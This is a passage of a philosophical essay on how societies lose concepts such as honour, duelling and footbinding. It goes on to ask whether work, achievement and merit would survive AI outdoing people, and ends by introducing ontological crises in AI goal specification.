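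Berger explained the change by contrasting honour with dignity. Honour belongs to people as holders of a social role, so a knight keeps his by doing what a knight should. Berger called honour "a direct expression of status" (quoted in *Teaching Honor and Dignity*) and said that it united social equals and marked them off from their inferiors. Dignity belongs to "the intrinsic humanity divested of all socially imposed roles or norms" (quoted in Tabletalk's *Honor Lost Altogether*, 2019), so a knight would still have it if he stopped being a knight, and his servant has just as much.

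Honour therefore needed roles that people could identify with for life, and modern institutions no longer supplied many of them. People came to move between jobs, towns and social circles, and to think of a role as something they played, separate from who they really were. Like seniority in the coopers' guild, the code of honour lost the conditions it depended on, without anyone having to refute it.

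Berger thought the discovery of dignity was one of the great moral achievements of the modern world, because it gave people left out of the old ranks, such as slaves and despised minorities, a claim to respect. According to a Carnegie Council review of a later book on honour, many people conclude that the end of honour is welcome because a world built on dignity is more equal, rational and peaceful. Berger was less sure. He thought that people who can't find an identity in their roles may have trouble finding one at all, and he expected them to eventually want firmer institutions, which would bring new codes of honour. He said the test of those codes would be whether they preserved what people had learned about dignity.

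Tabletalk, a Christian magazine, objects that honour required certain virtues and dignity requires none. This is true, but it is also why dignity protects people so well. Nobody has to be brave or well born to have it, so nobody can forfeit it. The drawback is that people can't earn dignity, so those who want to earn respect have to look for it elsewhere.

### How duelling and footbinding ended

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks people are wrong to say that honour is dead. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he argues that honour helped to end duelling, footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade. People had long known the arguments against these practices but carried on with them. According to his website, such practices end "only when they come into conflict with honor".

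British law already treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and the churches condemned it. Yet in March 1829 the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had publicly accused him of supporting the new King's College London as a cover for helping Catholics into power. Wellington fired and missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air and apologised. Hussein (2011), in *From ubiquitous to obsolete*, observes that the reasons duelling would end were already visible by then. Newspapers now told the whole country about gentlemen's quarrels, and plenty of readers found them funny. Men in trade had also begun to fight duels, so duelling no longer did much to show that a man was a gentleman.

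Appiah borrows Oscar Wilde's idea that war will fascinate people as long as they think it wicked, and will lose its fascination once they think it vulgar. The Independent's review of his book *The Honour Code* dates the gentry's turn against duelling to the 1830s. In 1844 the army's revised Articles of War declared it "suitable to the character of honourable men" to apologise for an insult or to accept such an apology. The last fatal duel between Englishmen in England took place the next year, sixteen years after a prime minister had fought a duel.

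Footbinding had lasted about a thousand years, and emperors had failed to stop it. Mothers began binding their daughters' feet in early childhood because respectable families expected a bride to have tiny feet. A family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter without a suitable husband. In the 1890s, after China had lost to Japan and the European powers, Chinese reformers began to argue that footbinding made their country a laughing stock. *Review of THE HONOR CODE* describes how anti-footbinding societies solved the marriage problem by having families promise both to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet. Every family that joined thus added to the number of men willing to marry women with unbound feet.

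Foot-binding ended quickly. When the American researcher Sidney Gamble surveyed families in Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, he found that over 99 percent of the women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of the girls born after 1919 did.

Appiah thinks people in both countries redirected honour rather than abolishing it. Englishmen still wanted to be gentlemen, but by 1852 John Henry Newman could describe a gentleman as "one who never inflicts pain". Chinese families still cared about their standing, but they now tied it to their country's standing in the world. Appiah wants to go further and "democratise honour", as he told Times Higher Education in *Unshackling a great notion*, so that it helps move people to do right without ranking them by birth.

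His "only" is too strong, at least for footbinding. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates draw on interviews with some 1,800 elderly women in the Chinese countryside. They argue that village mothers bound their daughters' feet partly to keep them spinning and weaving, and stopped when factory-made cloth made that work worthless. If they are right, machines ended the practice in many homes where nobody had signed a pledge. This was roughly what the barrel factory did to the guild, and few people would call the end of footbinding a loss.

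Other writers doubt that honour survived. *Review of THE HONOR CODE* questions whether it did in modern Western countries, and The New York Sun's *The Meaning of Honor* reports the scholar James Bowman's view that we live in "a post-honor society". The disagreement is partly about what honour means. Berger and Bowman mean a code that a whole society shares, and little of that is left. Appiah means a person's right to respect under a code that some group shares, and soldiers and surgeons, for example, still have that right. The history of duelling supports Appiah, because the same class of men still judged who was a gentleman but no longer thought a gentleman had to fight. The Victorian gentry still had reasons to care who was honourable, so for them the end of duelling was an adaptation.

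### Losses that nobody notices

Alasdair MacIntyre thought that Western societies had lost something much larger than honour without noticing. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) asks readers to imagine that mobs blame scientists for a series of environmental disasters, lynch them and burn their books, and that a government then bans the teaching of science. Generations later, people try to revive science from charred pages and instruments that nobody knows how to use. They recite what is left and argue over rival theories, and they think they are doing science, but they can't settle the arguments because they don't know what made the old statements worth believing.

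MacIntyre believed that moral language is in this condition. People once used words such as "duty" and "virtue" in communities that broadly agreed, following Aristotle, on what a human life was for. That agreement broke down between the late Middle Ages and the Enlightenment, but people kept the words. His main evidence is that moral arguments never end. In the American dispute over abortion, for example, each side reasons correctly from its own premises, but neither can give the other a reason to change its premises. As By Faith We Understand's *After Virtue* (2013) explains, he thought people had not noticed the loss because it was gradual and had shaped the historians who might have described it.

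He was not the first to make this kind of charge. In 1958 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought the moral "ought" had remained in use after belief in a divine lawgiver was lost, and she compared it to an idea of "criminal" that remained after the criminal courts were gone. Conant (2025), in *Nietzsche, Kierkegaard and Anscombe on Moral Unintelligibility*, compares her charge with two earlier ones without judging whether any of them is correct.

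MacIntyre's own real-life parallel is taboo. In the 1770s Captain Cook's sailors asked Polynesians why men and women could not eat together. They were told that it was taboo, but learned little about what that meant. MacIntyre suggests that the word had outlasted the beliefs that once explained it, and he cites as evidence how easily the Hawaiian king Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in 1819. It wasn't quite that easy, because the king's cousin Kekuaokalani took up arms for the old religion and died in battle that December. The sailors may also have got a poor explanation because they asked the wrong people.

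The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* notes that many philosophers would reply to MacIntyre that moral arguments go on forever because there are many reasonable views of how to live. On that view, endless argument is normal among free people, and nothing has broken down. Williams thought that stories of a whole and familiar community life shattered by the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution or the First World War were all equally mythical. Laidlaw (2016), writing from the anthropology of ethics, argues that one can accept much of MacIntyre's account without concluding that virtue is impossible in modern societies. MacIntyre denied that he was nostalgic. In a prologue he added in 2007, he wrote that plain people keep renewing the tradition of the virtues in their families, schools and clinics. But if they can do that, they can hardly have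 lost as much as the survivors in his story.

Cora Diamond's "Losing Your Concepts" (1988) suggests that philosophers in particular might overlook such a loss because they tend to assume that people have a concept if they can sort things by it. On that view, nobody could have lost the concept of a human being, since everyone can tell a person from a dog. Diamond thinks that having this concept also means taking part in "life-with-the-concept", which would include such things as naming babies and mourning the dead. Someone could identify every member of *Homo sapiens* and have little grasp of that life. In *Animals*, Crary traces through Diamond's work the related idea that using a word well requires a sense of which similarities between situations matter. A people could lose that sense while still sorting every case correctly.

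Diamond's idea seems hard to confirm from the inside. People who have lost a concept can't report that it is gone, because describing it would require them to still have at least part of it. A sceptic might add that when people stop mourning in the old way, their feelings have changed but their concept hasn't. The idea is easier to test where some people, sometimes grandparents, keep a concept that others have lost. They can describe what the young no longer see, though the young may suspect them of merely preferring the past.

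Williams's claim that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge is more precise. He meant that people can lose knowledge they once had, not that their old beliefs turn out to be false or were never knowledge. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, discusses Williams's example of chastity, a concept most people in modern societies have given up or drifted away from over the past two centuries. In a village that lived by the concept, a woman's neighbours could know that she was chaste, just as soldiers can know that one of them is brave. Later generations learn more about history and human nature, and stop believing some of what gave the concept its point. They can no longer use the concept to make their own judgements, so they can no longer know that someone is chaste, though they can still see that their great-grandparents knew such things.

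Moore offers a comparison that helps explain this apparent paradox. Before 1969, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we cannot now know that nobody has ever walked on the moon, because our place in time has changed. Williams thought people's ethical point of view could change in a similar way.

Moore draws the main objection from Williams's own book on Descartes, where Williams says that knowledge is of what is there anyway. If the villagers really knew something about the world, a full account of the world should include it, and thinking harder should not put that knowledge out of reach. Moore answers that we can recognise that others know something without sharing their knowledge. Other philosophers, including John McDowell and Hilary Putnam, have disagreed with Williams. Moore once did too, but he changed his mind, and *More on Williams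 on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection* (2024) defends Williams's claim again.

Moore is more sceptical of Williams's further claim that there is no way back. People can't return to 1968, but it isn't clear what stops them from taking up an old concept again. Moore imagines people who draw a moral distinction because they think it matches a genetic one, and then discover that it doesn't. As long as they remember why they dropped the distinction, they can't use it again with any confidence. This is convincing, but it applies to concepts that rested on a mistake. The Crow never discovered that they had been wrong about coups, so this wouldn't have stopped them from taking up the concept again.

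Williams did not think that losing ethical knowledge was always bad, or that having it was necessarily the best ethical state, since people who lose it may understand themselves and their history better. A village that stopped talking about chastity, for example, lost some ethical knowledge, but many of its women were probably glad. Williams also thought that trying to protect traditional knowledge by suppressing reflection could only end in disaster.

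### Telling a loss from a release

Most people would agree that Britain was better off without duelling and that the Crow suffered when they could no longer count coups. A good rule for judging whether losing a concept harms a society or frees it should therefore separate these two cases.

One rule is to ask the people affected whether they endorse the change afterwards. The Victorian gentry did. Plenty Coups was proud of having sided with the Americans, but he mourned the life that had ended. The rule gives the right answers in these cases, but people tend to adapt what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. If a young Crow man in 1910 had said that he had no interest in war honours, he might have been sincere, but his lack of interest might have reflected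 life on the reservation more than the worth of the honours. The same doubt applies to a duellist's grandson who thinks duels are absurd, because he grew up without any to fight.

Williams describes a case that helps show which endorsements to trust. Suppose that Martians threaten to destroy the Earth unless human beings agree on a single way of life, and that within a couple of generations they do. Their agreement would not be evidence about whether that life is good. But if the Martians could withdraw the threat, without replacing it with a myth or preventing anyone from thinking, and people still lived contentedly in the new way, it must be a satisfactory way to live. The end of duelling passes this test, because anyone in Britain can argue for duels and nobody is tempted to fight one. Nobody could have run the test on the Crow in 1910, because the government that had ended their wars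 still controlled their lives.

People's refusal to endorse a change doesn't settle whether it was bad, either. MacIntyre points out that when a tradition has failed to solve its own problems, its followers may be unable to see that it has failed. And some people have good reason to resent a change that was right. The historian Dorothy Ko, in *Cinderella's Sisters* (2005), describes how campaigns against footbinding humiliated women whose feet were already bound and who had suffered for years to meet the old standard.

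A second rule is to ask whether people would have endorsed the change before it could alter what they wanted. A Crow warrior in 1870 would certainly have refused to give up coups. But many British gentlemen in 1800 would have refused to give up duelling, so this rule would have blocked a change that freed people as well as one that deprived them. It works better to ask what people would accept if everyone else accepted it too. Before his fatal duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote that he opposed duelling on principle, but he went anyway. He would not refuse a challenge alone, though he might well have welcomed an end to duelling for everyone. The Chinese families who signed the double pledge were in the same position. Even this question can't help when people have no idea what would replace the old way, and a Seneca man in 1798 would probably have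 laughed at the thought of earning respect behind a plough.

The third rule is to check whether people can still understand what they gave up. Used alone, it gets both cases nearly backwards. The Crow understood coups well, and this made the loss more painful. The British gentry came to find duelling ridiculous, and people who find a practice ridiculous are already forgetting why anyone cared about it. Understanding a practice also doesn't make it available again. Williams's example is the medieval samurai, whose outlook people today can study but could not live by without deceiving themselves. But understanding affects how far one should trust the first rule. People who know what duelling did for the men who fought can ask whether anything else now does the same, and their approval of the end of duelling counts for more than the approval of people who only find it funny.

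None of these rules takes account of how much people still had after the loss. When duelling ended, a gentleman still had his rank, his money, his clubs and the libel courts, and men like him had made the change themselves. When the Crow could no longer fight, they lost most of their ways of earning respect at about the same time, and another government had forced the change on them. Still, the Crow also gained from the end of the fighting. By 1890 a mother had much less reason to fear that her son would die on a raid, though she might not have been able to say what he could do instead to make her proud.

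## Would work and achievement still make sense if AI did everything better?

Parents today can usually say what would make them proud of a child, and it tends to involve a good job or something difficult done well. AI could make both rarer without making either meaningless. After photography, fewer painters could make a living from portraits, but everyone still knew what it was to paint a good one. Or AI could do to work and achievement what the barrel factory did to seniority, so that nothing anyone did would count as either.

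### What makes something an achievement

Winning at chess is an achievement in a way that winning the lottery is not. The philosopher Gwen Bradford explained the difference in her book *Achievement* (2015). Her shorter account in *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016) defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product. The product need not be worth anything. Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay achieved something by reaching the top of Everest, even though standing there was of no use to anyone.

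Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm. Competence means, roughly, that people know what they are doing. Someone whose plan is hopelessly confused isn't competent, but Bradford allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

Bradford argues that difficulty can make something good, even though most people avoid it when they can. In her view, difficult tasks exercise the will, competent action exercises reason, and using such capacities is part of living well. She points to hobbies as evidence, since people bake their own bread when they could easily buy better.

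Even if an AI could easily do what someone is trying to do, Bradford's conditions for achievement can all still be met. Hundreds of people a year still climb Everest, although a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. But AI can weaken the reason for doing the work oneself, because other people sometimes need the product. A chemist who spent ten years finding a drug that an AI could have found in an afternoon would have achieved something, but patients would have waited ten years for the drug. Bradford accepts that achievement often has to give way to more pressing things.

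If the AI did the work, the conditions for achievement aren't met. Someone who asks an AI for a proof and gets one did nothing difficult, and her competence didn't cause the result. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing Bradford's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, imagines gaining the knowledge in a dissertation from a magic pill. Someone who swallowed the pill would know as much as the person who wrote the dissertation, but would have achieved nothing.

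The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm worry particularly about the many jobs in which people and machines share the work. They judge an achievement partly by how valuable the result is, how far the person, rather than luck, brought it about, and how much effort or training it took. Automation can reduce all three even for people who keep their jobs, and Danaher and Nyholm call the resulting shortfall an "achievement gap". For example, a warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route may run all day without deciding anything.

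In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter separates a weak claim from a strong one in their argument. The weak claim, that automation may open some achievement gaps, is almost certainly true. The strong claim, that people will have fewer chances to achieve things on balance, is harder to show because new tools also give people difficult new things to do. For example, someone might direct a hundred AI agents at once, though this stays worthwhile only as long as the agents need direction.

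### Unnecessary obstacles

If AI did everything better, people could still choose to do things the hard way, and the philosopher Bernard Suits thought this would be enough for a good life. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends games as the ideal of existence. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, quotes his description of games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but won't carry it there by hand, because then she wouldn't be playing golf. A robot that never missed a putt wouldn't spoil the game for her, since she has already turned down easier ways of getting the ball in.

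Suits imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need. One resident wants to build houses, though anyone can have a house by asking, and another wants to do science, though the computers already have the answers. Both can do this work if they refuse the machines' help, but it then becomes a game. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of this utopia collapsing. Its people realise that they have only been playing, and many decide that such lives aren't worth living. Some persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better, or that long-solved scientific problems need solving again.

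Suits's vision suggests that Bradford's definition leaves out whether anyone needs the work. A builder may enjoy the difficulty of building but also want a family to need the house. He can keep the work difficult by refusing help from machines, but he can't make a family need the house that way.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes further than Suits by asking what would still have a point if machines made even leisure activities unnecessary. People wouldn't need to exercise if a drug made them just as fit, or to go shopping if an AI knew better than they did what they would like. Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might even hand over child-rearing, because a robot would teach better and never snap at the child. Lederman isn't convinced. He thinks the value of people helping one another in small ways might outweigh the fact that they do it worse than machines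 would.

Bostrom thinks that some purposes would survive. People can set themselves goals that only their own effort would meet, such as climbing a mountain unaided. They can also give one another such goals. If a friend asks you to speak at her wedding, a better speech by a robot wouldn't be what she asked for. In both cases, somebody wants a particular person to do the thing, so a more capable machine is no substitute. This gives a rough test of which activities AI could make pointless, and people in several fields have already had to apply it to what they do.

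### Go and chess after the machines won

In March 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a Korean Go player with 18 international titles, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, at 36, and played his farewell match against another Go program. Lederman quotes him as saying that losing "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing". He also said that even if he were the best human player, he would face "an entity that cannot be defeated".

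Whether Lee had anything left to achieve depends on whom people compare him with. Bradford considers a similar case, in which a virtuoso effortlessly plays a piece that most violinists could not play. She replies that the performance can count as an achievement because the piece is difficult for violinists in general. Arpaly doubts that this can explain the value of effortless work, since on Bradford's view the value comes from effort that somebody actually makes. But people do judge one another by what is difficult for people in general. They don't think less of a sprinter because cars are faster. Lee had been comparing himself with all Go players, human or machine, and until 2016 all the good ones were human.

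Most professional Go players went on competing with each other, and they improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their play, measured against a superhuman program, had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

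The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Lederman observes that chess has never been more popular. But Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, complains that computers have made the world championship less interesting by reducing much of it to technical preparation. He thinks this is why people have taken up Fischer Random, a version in which the pieces start in shuffled positions so that players can't memorise openings.

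Chess and Go are the easiest cases for people who expect achievement to survive AI. People have always played them for the contest, and nobody outside the game needed the moves. Players can also start a new game whenever they like, while a discovery can be made only once.

### When the product runs out

Lederman grew up admiring the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott. Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Scott arrived a month later, in his own words "without the reward of priority". A place can be discovered only once, and Lederman fears that AI will make the remaining intellectual discoveries before people can.

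Something like this happened to the hobby of decompiling video games in 2026. Volunteers had spent years working backwards from finished games to their source code. The work suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check whether the rebuilt code reproduces the original game. In October, 404 Media reported that the hobbyist site decomp.dev had announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

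A volunteer could still achieve something, by Bradford's definition, by decompiling a game by hand. But the volunteers had been making something that didn't yet exist, and they had needed each other's help. AI supplied what was missing and removed much of the need for help, as the mission's steel axes reduced the need for trading partners. Some volunteers may carry on because they enjoy the puzzle. They would then be playing a game in Suits's sense, though they might be lonelier than before.

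Mathematicians faced the same problem on a larger scale that autumn. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes mathematicians responding with grief, anger and a search for fresh ideas. It quotes a warning that "if we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years".

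Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that machines have been better than people at sums for decades. Lederman tells the story of William Shanks, who calculated π by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, almost 200 of them wrong. Shanks also spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. Mathematicians didn't grieve much either, because they had come to see proving things as their real work.

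In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), David Bessis, who gave up mathematical research more than 15 years ago, argues that AI could destroy mathematics and yet barely touch it. The apparent contradiction comes from what he calls the theorem economy, in which mathematicians earn credit by being first to prove a result. He contrasts this with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that the real product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding".

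Bessis gives an example from his own career of how mathematics can fail to reward work that would improve understanding. He announced what he considers his best theorem at the bottom of his last slide at a conference, and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that some young mathematician would do it. But he had already claimed the result, so nobody else could get credit for it and nobody had a reason to write it up. Somebody probably would have written the proof if the profession had rewarded understanding above all.

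In the same essay, he imagined an AI lab producing a two-million-line computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. Alpöge's proof arrived after seven months and ran to 17 million lines. Two days before its release, Bessis told a packed lecture hall in Paris that mathematics wasn't finished. But in *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) wrote that something huge was over, "and it's not coming back".

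*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as saying that the old picture of a lone genius working for years in an attic belonged to a "heroic age". Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge's proof in November still needed that work. It came as code that no human had read through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

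AI may soon explain proofs better than any mathematician, and it would then take over the work of digesting proofs for others, as well as the work of proving. But anyone who wants to understand a theorem will still have to do so herself, even if an AI proves it for her. Lederman makes the related suggestion that understanding some truths is good in itself, even for people who weren't the first to understand them. He finds little personal consolation in this, though, because he was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it".

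### Who gets the credit?

The Navier–Stokes announcement also started a fight over credit. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published a statement about related work that he and Alpöge had been doing with heavy use of AI, including OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports their concern that this work may have influenced OpenAI's result without acknowledgement. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work. Buckmaster recalls that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" (reposted by the programmer Lemmer-Webber, 2026).

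According to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, Buckmaster credited the central ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Buckmaster and Alpöge had extended the pair's approach with help from several AI models, though he called some of the models' early drafts almost unreadable. The title page of OpenAI's paper, by contrast, names only "OPENAI" as author. The Belgian researcher objects that readers therefore can't tell who contributed the strategy, or what the company's staff and the AI each did. Voss reports that 25 Fields medallists then signed an open letter criticising AI labs for putting speed ahead of checking results, crediting people and passing on understanding.

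Mathematicians were fighting over credit in September 2026, so they were still using the concept of achievement. But it had become difficult to apply Bradford's condition that the person's competence must cause the product. Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which leaves him credit for the earlier part of the work. Mathematicians could work out rules for such cases, much as the Crow had rules for several warriors who struck the same enemy. A future proof to which no person contributed anything difficult would be a harder case, because there would be no human achievement to credit.

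### What people get from a job

A paid job gives people several things they could in principle get separately. The most obvious is income, which pensioners and heirs have without working. Earning a living, however, requires work that someone will pay for. If nobody would pay for anything a father could do, a government payment might feed his children as well as his wages had, but nothing he did would count as providing for them. Being a provider is perhaps the work-related idea most exposed to conceptual loss.

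Jobs also make people useful to others. Lederman thinks meeting other people's needs is clearly good in itself, and that a world in which machines met them all would have lost something. But he rejects the view that such a world would be worse overall, and finds it narcissistic to mourn the end of disease because it deprives someone of the chance to be a hero. He also thinks people who worry about the end of work forget how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, started a movement among overworked young Chinese with a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", about giving up his job to cycle to Tibet and read philosophy.

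The other two things are a daily structure and social standing. The best-known evidence about them comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study in 1933. Their team kept a file on all 478 families, recorded what people ate, asked them to write down how they had spent a day, and secretly timed them walking along the main street.

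The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. Between 1929 and 1931, the number of books they borrowed from the library fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly and stopped often, while women, who still had households to run, walked faster. When one man tried to account for the hour before noon, he could write only that in the meantime it had become midday. The researchers found that when the men looked back on their free time, they were "unable to recall anything worth mentioning", which is similar to what Plenty Coups said.

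But the villagers had lost their wages as well as their work. Benefits were low and eventually ran out, and people could lose them for earning a little on the side. The researchers sorted families by state of mind, which closely followed income. Families they called unbroken averaged 34 schillings a month per adult, counting children as fractions of an adult. The resigned averaged 30, the despairing 25 and the apathetic 19. Marienthal is therefore poor evidence about how people would live without work if they had enough money.

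*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) comes closer to isolating the effect of social standing. It uses German survey data to follow people who were unemployed when they reached retirement. Retiring changed little about how they spent their days, but they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. Life satisfaction hardly changed for people who retired from a job. Much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from being someone who ought to have a job and doesn't. That misery might largely disappear in a society where nobody expected adults to work.

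### The generation in between

People who have built their lives around jobs can't move to such a society overnight, and they aren't in one yet. Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16 percent used it every day. These figures don't show how many people AI has replaced. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could automate half or more of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026).

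Some evidence suggests that AI could affect work that people would miss. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful people find their occupations with two estimates of those occupations' exposure to automation. The more exposed occupations scored worse when exposure was measured by a 2013 estimate, but slightly better when it was measured by one from 2023. The newer relationship is weak, but it gives little support to the hope that machines will take only the jobs that nobody likes.

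Scripter is interested in the years between the first mass layoffs and a society that has learned to live without jobs. People who fear those years are often told they can find meaning elsewhere, for example in family, sport or volunteering. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that work matters so much now mainly because it takes up so much of people's lives. Scripter grants that the link between work and meaning is a product of circumstances, but thinks this makes the loss worse for people whose circumstances created the link. A designer who loses her career at fifty may agree that music is a fine thing to live for, but she still can't play an instrument, and she has spent thirty years becoming someone who cares about design.

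Scripter argues that a source of meaning can exist without being open to a particular person, which he calls the accessibility problem. He uses "meaning whack" for one person's sudden loss of a source of meaning, and "meaning wipe" for the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. If self-driving lorries replaced drivers within a few years, a man who loved life on the road would suffer both. He couldn't look for the same job in the next town, and he would have little time to become someone who finds meaning in other things. For the same reason, Scripter doubts that a universal basic income would be enough, though he suspects it may be necessary.

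Lederman has had what he calls fits of dread since ChatGPT appeared, and he tried to work out whether they reflected something true about human values. He decided they mostly didn't. One of his arguments is that if we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had been any worse. This works for Fleming because the aliens never sent any penicillin, so his patients still needed his. A mathematician whose theorem an AI has already published is more like someone who discovers penicillin when every pharmacy already stocks it.

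Lederman's final position doesn't depend on Fleming, though. He thinks a world where human work isn't needed could be much better than ours, but that he would still grieve in it. He compares this to the changes in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's family lives. Its dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge, and names for every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up, too fast to name the places along the way. Old people regret the loss but don't want to go back, because in those days they couldn't be sure of a meal.

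Both men describe a loss that people would understand well. Scripter remarks that an economist who loses her job to a machine may be able to explain exactly why, but that this doesn't make the loss easier to bear. In Dreyfus's terms, work would have become impossible for these people without becoming unintelligible. It might become unintelligible to their grandchildren, who could find it strange that anyone had wanted to spend forty years in an office job. Some people already find it strange. A 2018 essay in The Hedgehog Review argued that Americans expect far too much meaning from their jobs.

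The German retirement study suggests that how people feel about not working depends a lot on what their society calls them. Retirement is a respectable way to have no job, and a forty-year-old driver displaced by AI has no equivalent. If he had one, he might still miss driving, but he would have less reason to feel ashamed.

### Is merit like counting coups?

An editorial in the American magazine The Point argues that AI threatens the concept of merit, which underlies both work and achievement. The editors compare merit to counting coups because modern societies use merit to decide who deserves honour or shame. People have always argued about who has merit and how much it should count, but the editors think AI could make the concept itself unintelligible by blurring the line between a machine's work and work that people can take pride in as their own. They expect that doing many kinds of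 work oneself will soon seem a hobbyist's preference, like using a typewriter. They also think that if all that matters about a piece of writing is whether it "works", words such as "fraud" and "authenticity" will lose any meaning we would recognise.

Cheating, the most familiar example, is weak evidence for this. A student who hands in an AI's essay as her own wants credit for having written it, so she relies on other people still caring who wrote it. She makes it harder for her teacher to tell who has merit, a serious problem that schools can reduce with supervised and oral exams. Cheating is more like the town closing the coopers' workshops than like the factory.

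The editors' example of love letters also counts against them. They ask what would be left of romantic love if people could no longer explain why it matters that the lover wrote the letter, but this is one of the last things people are likely to forget. The plot of the play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897) depends on the audience caring that one man writes letters for another to sign. A tenant would probably not mind learning that an AI had written her lease, but she would mind if it had written a marriage proposal she received.

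Their argument is stronger for work that people value mainly because others need it. A good translator earns respect partly because her skill is hard to acquire and partly because readers depend on it. If AI translated better, she could still translate for pleasure, but people would no longer use her skill to decide whom to hire, trust or thank. With enough cases like hers, people would have much less use for the concept of merit, though each case would look at the time like a small change in one profession.

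The editors concede that modern societies have nothing like the Crow's single coherent way of life. A Crow man in 1870 owed his rank, his reputation and much of his wife's honour to the same few deeds. A modern accountant may also be a father, a goalkeeper and the person his neighbours go to when something breaks. If AI took over accounting, he would lose much of his standing but keep the rest, and the people around him would still know what to admire in him. Merit is also a much broader concept than a coup. It survived when skills such as beautiful handwriting and fast mental arithmetic stopped counting as merits, because people found other things to praise.

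In the past, a machine usually took over one skill at a time, and people could move to another. AI could overtake people at accounting, translation and household repairs within a few years of each other. An accountant who lost his clients to AI might then lose the neighbours who came to him for repairs. He would still be a father and a goalkeeper, because his children and his team want him in particular. But a man who had given up family and sport for his career would have little left for others to admire.

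## Can an AI be given a goal whose terms may stop applying?

An accountant who loses his clients can look for another way to earn respect, and his neighbours can decide whether to respect him for it. Suppose engineers built an AI system to help people earn merit, and defined merit by the jobs people did at the time. Once those jobs were gone, the system would still have the same definition. Its behaviour would then depend on how the engineers had stated the goal.

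### Goals and world models

In the simplest theory, an agent has a model of the world, which consists of the set S of states the world could be in and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Its goal is a utility function, U: S → ℝ, which gives each state a real number. The agent chooses the actions that lead to the highest utility on average. For an agent that valued coups, U(s) might be the number of coups that warriors have counted in state s.

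Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes what goes wrong when an agent replaces its model of the world. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function takes atoms as input, so the agent can't use it to evaluate anything in the new model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model.

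Even a goal that looks precise can contain terms that stop applying. LessWrong's *ontology identification* considers an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition relies on the agent's idea of a carbon atom, which may change as the agent learns more physics.

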